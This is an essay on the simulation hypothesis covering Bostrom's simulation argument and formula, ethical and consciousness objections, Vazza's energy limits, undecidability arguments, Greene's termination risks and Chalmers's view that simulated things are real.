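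Even perfect data wouldn't let a simulation reproduce our past if some events at the atomic scale are truly random. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) similarly concludes that limits on prediction prevent a simulated part of a universe from evolving exactly as the original does. A different mutation or night of conception produces a different person, so a run that started in the year 1000 would soon contain nobody from our history books. Makers could discard the runs that contradicted surviving records, but a huge number of histories would fit those records and differ in everything nobody wrote down.

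For many purposes, the differences from real history are an advantage. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* gives the example of comparing many runs with different starting conditions to find the causes of the First World War. Bostrom's definition of an ancestor simulation includes such variations on the makers' real history.

### Three alternatives and a formula

If makers run many histories for each one that happened without a computer, most people who have ever lived are simulated. Bostrom built his simulation argument on this thought. In his 2003 paper, he calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that the laws of physics allow. He assumes that such a civilisation would have ample computing power and that a sufficiently detailed simulated brain would be conscious. He then argues that at least one of these statements is true:

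1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

His formula for the share of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, and f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and able to do so. N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that each interested civilisation runs. Their product is the number of simulated histories for every unsimulated one. The average number of people per history cancels out because Bostrom assumes it is the same for simulated and unsimulated histories.

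If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.01), and each posthuman civilisation interested in running simulations runs a million of them (N_I = 10⁶), the result depends on how many are interested.

| Interested posthuman civilisations (f_I) | Simulated histories per unsimulated one | Share of people who are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
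| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | about 0.01% |

Bostrom thinks that if a fraction *x* of people like you are simulated, and nothing in your experience indicates whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are simulated should be *x*. He compares this to having a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people have it and you haven't taken a test, you should be 30% confident that you have it.

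The philosopher Brian Weatherson criticised this step in 2003. On some theories of knowledge, a person looking at an ordinary tree has better evidence than a simulated person with the same experience, so the two needn't be equally unsure whether they're simulated. This leaves a gap in the argument for anyone who holds such a theory, but it's hard to see how the person looking at the ordinary tree could use her better evidence to work out that she isn't simulated.

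A common objection is that we might be the original generation, living before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that simulated people would find this idea just as tempting. If simulated people will eventually far outnumber original ones, nearly everyone who guesses that they came first will be wrong.

The argument doesn't establish that we are simulated. In 2003 Bostrom recommended dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. Now he says only that the simulation hypothesis has a "substantial probability", and he thinks most people who find one of the alternatives obvious are overconfident. If we were about to switch on ancestor simulations of our own, however, we would have strong evidence against the first two alternatives, leaving only the third.

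### How complete an ethical ban would have to be

Bostrom's second alternative might be true because advanced civilisations come to see ancestor simulations as wrong. This is plausible, since it is hard to justify putting billions of people through plague and famine. But the table shows that such a ban would need to be almost universal. On its numbers, if only one posthuman civilisation in 10,000 ran ancestor simulations, it would still create as many simulated people as there are unsimulated ones. To bring the simulated share below 1%, all but about one in a million would have to refrain.

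A million simulations is also a modest number. Even at Bostrom's highest estimate of the computation a brain needs, one of the planet-sized computers he describes could run about two trillion human histories in a year. If every civilisation that wanted to run simulations ran that many, a ban would have to hold in all but about one in two trillion civilisations.

Bostrom adds that agreement about ethics wouldn't be enough to prevent ancestor simulations, because a society would also have to stop any dissenters who owned a big enough computer. Turchin and colleagues point out that our simulators needn't be human. Even if our descendants banned ancestor simulations forever, an alien civilisation could still simulate creatures like us.

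These figures may understate the chance of a ban, because civilisations might not decide independently. Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent society recognises that the practice is wrong and can easily prevent it, in which case f_I would be close to zero. But someone who gives that possibility a 50% chance, and otherwise expects one posthuman civilisation in 100 to be interested, should still put the chance that we are simulated at about 50%.

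One can also argue that we probably have no makers, because decent makers wouldn't have created a world with smallpox, and ours had it for thousands of years. The argument has some force. The first row of the table has 100 simulated histories for every unsimulated one. If decent makers produced 99 of those 100 and left smallpox out, anyone who finds smallpox in her history books can rule out those 99. That leaves one simulated history and one unsimulated one, so the chance that she is simulated falls from 99% to 50%.

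A few indifferent makers are therefore enough to leave open the possibility that we are simulated. The existence of smallpox would lower the chance to 1% only if decent makers produced 9,999 of every 10,000 simulations.

Bostrom mentions that decent makers might also have produced a world that seems like ours by leaving out all the suffering and giving us false memories of it. He calls this idea far-fetched and notes that you can take it seriously only while you aren't suffering, since any present pain, such as a toothache, would refute it.

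### If they can't suffer, we aren't among them

The ethics of simulating people and the simulation argument both depend on the premise that a computer running the right program can be conscious. If it can't, simulated plague victims feel nothing, and on most views of moral status nobody can wrong them. We also can't be simulated, because we do feel things. If a computer can be conscious, people who make simulations may be causing terrible suffering, and we may be living in a simulation ourselves.

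A researcher who says that her simulated people almost certainly feel nothing, but that we probably live in a simulation ourselves, contradicts herself unless she thinks the computer running us differs from hers in a way that matters for consciousness. It might, if integrated information theory is right that consciousness depends on the hardware. Even proof that we were simulated would show only that some machine can support a conscious person.

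If she is only 1% confident that simulated people can be conscious, she can be more than 1% confident that she is simulated only if she accepts a disputed rule of reasoning. Some philosophers think we should favour theories in proportion to how many observers they imply. With 100 simulated histories for each unsimulated one, this rule would raise her confidence that she is simulated from 1% to 50%. Bostrom doesn't accept the rule, which would also make us nearly certain that the universe contains a vast number of observers before anyone had looked.

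Makers might also save money by simulating only one person in full and filling the rest of the world with crude "shadow-people". Bostrom calculates that most simulated people would live in these one-person simulations only if they outnumbered full ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one. So even someone convinced that she is simulated has no good reason to think that her neighbours are not conscious, or to treat them as if they were not.

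### Whether physics rules it out

All of this assumes that somebody could build the computer. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) argues that nobody could in a universe like ours. His argument rests on the energy needed to store and process information. He estimates how much information a simulation would need using the holographic principle, an idea from the study of black holes which says that the most information a region can hold depends on its surface area.

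| What the makers simulate | Finest detail | Vazza's result |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | The Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres | It would take more energy than the universe contains |
| The Earth | The Planck length | Starting would take the energy in all the stars of a globular cluster, and each time step would take about as much again |
| The Earth | The scale that high-energy neutrinos probe | Starting would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but each simulated second would take geological ages to compute |

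The last case is the most favorable to the makers. The more energy a particle has, the smaller the distances it can probe. IceCube, a detector buried in the ice at the South Pole, has recorded neutrinos that passed through the Earth, some with wavelengths around a millionth of the width of a proton. Vazza concludes that the makers would have to simulate the whole planet at that scale. He assumes they have the fastest computer he thinks physics allows, a tiny black hole whose output they would read from its radiation. Splitting the work among processors wouldn't help, because each would have less energy and run more slowly. Quantum computers wouldn't help either, because the limits apply to any machine.

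Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulating the universe down to the quantum level was obviously infeasible, and he now replies that Vazza's argument misses the point. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary in the same journal. In a blog post about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they defend the shortcut described earlier, in which makers add fine detail only where the inhabitants look. For IceCube, makers would produce the right flashes of light in the ice but could leave out the rock that the neutrino had supposedly crossed.

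Vazza anticipated the reply. He accepts that physics can't exclude a simulation of just one person's experience, but he thinks that simulating a world shared by many people, some of whom do experiments, would quickly require a detailed model of the planet. Edge and Brown object, rightly I think, that he asserts this without showing it. But the makers would have to do more than fake a few flashes. Bostrom says that they would have to simulate our computers down to the individual logic elements, because we can check the results.

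Simulating the brains themselves wouldn't be an obstacle in principle. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, a limit Vazza also relies on. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, simulating eight billion brains at Bostrom's highest estimate would take at least 2.3 megawatts, less than a large wind turbine can produce. Today's computers use billions of times more energy than the minimum, but even that would be far less than the energy of a globular cluster. Edge and Brown's own evidence that experience takes little computation is weaker. They cite research that puts human information processing at about ten bits a second, but that is the rate at which people turn what they perceive into behaviour, not the amount of computation in a brain.

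Vazza also let six physical constants of the makers' universe vary at random and found combinations that would make the low-resolution Earth simulation possible. Edge and Brown see this as a major concession. The result doesn't help the case for ancestor simulations much, though, because makers simulating their own past would presumably give it their own physics. On Mastodon in April 2026, Vazza joked that the two sides could tell each other forever that they had missed the point, and said he stood by his view.

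Another objection rests on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) uses this and related theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin to argue that no algorithm can capture everything about physical reality. Since every simulation runs an algorithm, the paper concludes that the universe can't be a simulation.

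The blog post *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* replies that a computer can run a system even when some questions about that system are undecidable. In the Game of Life, for example, squares on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules. No general method can determine whether a pattern will eventually die out, yet a phone can run the pattern step by step. The existence of unanswerable questions therefore doesn't rule out a simulation. To do that, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature does something no computer could carry out or closely imitate.

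Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, draws on theorems about computation to reach the opposite conclusion. He assumes that a computer could in principle carry out any physical process. He then uses a result about programs that work with their own code to prove that we could be in a simulation, even one that we are running ourselves. The proof counters the claim that the idea is logically incoherent, but it doesn't refute Vazza's objection, because a computation can be possible in principle and still take more energy than anyone has.

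### The danger of building one, or of finding out

If we are simulated, our makers' computer also has to run every simulation we create. Greene argues that this makes ancestor simulations dangerous to the people who build them. If you asked your computer to simulate you at your computer, the simulated computer would contain another simulation, which would contain another, and the program would never finish. Programmers usually terminate such a program, and our makers might do the same to us. We would have most reason to fear this just before starting our first ancestor simulation, because that is when we would have the best evidence that we were simulated ourselves.

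Greene's example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that can run millions of simulations of her own past life. To prevent endless nesting, it deletes any simulated Margaret who decides to run the program and lets the others live out their lives. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and gives not running it a value of 0. If *p* is the probability that she is unsimulated given that she runs it, then running it has an expected value of

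p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

With a million simulated Margarets who all reason as she does, *p* is about one in a million, so the expected value of running the program is almost −1 and she shouldn't run it. But if she refrains for reasons that the original Margaret would share, the original refrained too and there are no simulated Margarets. Greene concludes that a rational Margaret should not run the program and should believe that she is unsimulated.

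This calculation treats Margaret's choice as evidence about her situation. Causal decision theorists think she should consider only what her choice would cause, and some of them think she can't reach a stable decision, because running the program seems more dangerous the more certain she is that she will run it.

If whole civilisations reason like Margaret, Bostrom's second alternative could be true because of prudence, even if nobody cares about the simulated people. But our makers might not behave like her program. Bostrom points out that they could limit how much computing we used, or end the simulation without ending its inhabitants. Greene replies that interfering would spoil historical research, and that physicists wouldn't run a collider experiment with even a 0.001% chance of destroying the world unless the rewards were extreme. That is a good rule when someone can estimate the risk,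 but nobody can say whether the risk here is 1% or one in a trillion.

Greene has a similar worry about testing whether we are simulated. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2014) suggested looking for signs that space is a grid, which might affect the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. Turchin and colleagues describe another test, which looked for computer memory errors caused by radiation in the makers' world. The error rate fell when the computer was moved to a shielded bunker, so the radiation evidently came from our world.

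Greene compares testing whether we live in a simulation to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If we discovered that we do, the discovery might ruin the simulation as a model of unsimulated history, so its makers might switch it off. A test that found nothing would be only weak evidence that we are not simulated, because good makers could hide the signs.

Two other philosophers have replied that the discovery would probably change very little. People would still face wars, pandemics and climate change, and most already believe that somebody created the world. A false but convincing result could cause the same excitement in an unsimulated world, so makers studying unsimulated history might still want to see what happened next. Makers who suspected that they were simulated too might be especially interested in a civilisation that found out, and more likely to shut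 down one that never did. Since we can imagine makers who would punish either choice, caution is no reason to avoid the test.

This is a good answer to Greene's worry about tests, but it doesn't remove the worry about ancestor simulations, because the makers would still have to supply the extra computing however interesting they found us. Bostrom thinks it would be wiser not to run a test that could settle whether we are simulated, though he doubts we could design one. He considers it safe to think about the question, because people in an unsimulated world would think about it too.

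He also sees a reason for makers at every level to behave well. None of them, even those who aren't simulated, can be sure that they aren't, so all of them have to consider that someone may reward or punish them for how they treat the people they create. But this reason is weak, because nobody knows what our makers would reward, and they might prefer an exciting war to a well-run world.

### Who made our world, and out of what

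In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that if we discovered we were simulated, the things around us would still be real. He treats the simulation hypothesis as the claim that somebody made our world and that, beneath the level of particles, it consists of computation. Neither part implies that trees don't exist. Tables still exist even though physicists discovered that they are mostly empty space, and they would still exist if atoms turned out to be patterns in a computer.

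On this view, most of what we believe about our origins would still be true. Humans would still be descended from earlier apes, the Black Death would still have killed a large part of Europe's population, and biologists would still explain the shape of a finch's beak as they do now. We would have to add that, before the Big Bang, someone wrote a program and started it. This addition might resemble a religious creation story, but as Bostrom stresses, the makers would be natural beings who obeyed the laws of their own universe.

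Chalmers's reassurance works best if the simulation has run through the history we believe in. If its makers started it in 1900, with fossils already in the rocks and memories already in people's heads, no dinosaur ever lived in our world and nobody in it died of the Black Death. The shortcuts that make a simulation feasible cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If the makers never computed the inside of the Earth, geologists are wrong about what is down there, even if their theories predict earthquakes well.

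The first simulations with observers would probably take shortcuts by putting copied minds into a roughly rendered world. A woman who grew up in that world would be right that evolution explains why she fears snakes and gets goose bumps when cold, but wrong to think that her ancestors evolved there. That evolution would have happened in the makers' world, to the ancestors of the person whose brain they copied.
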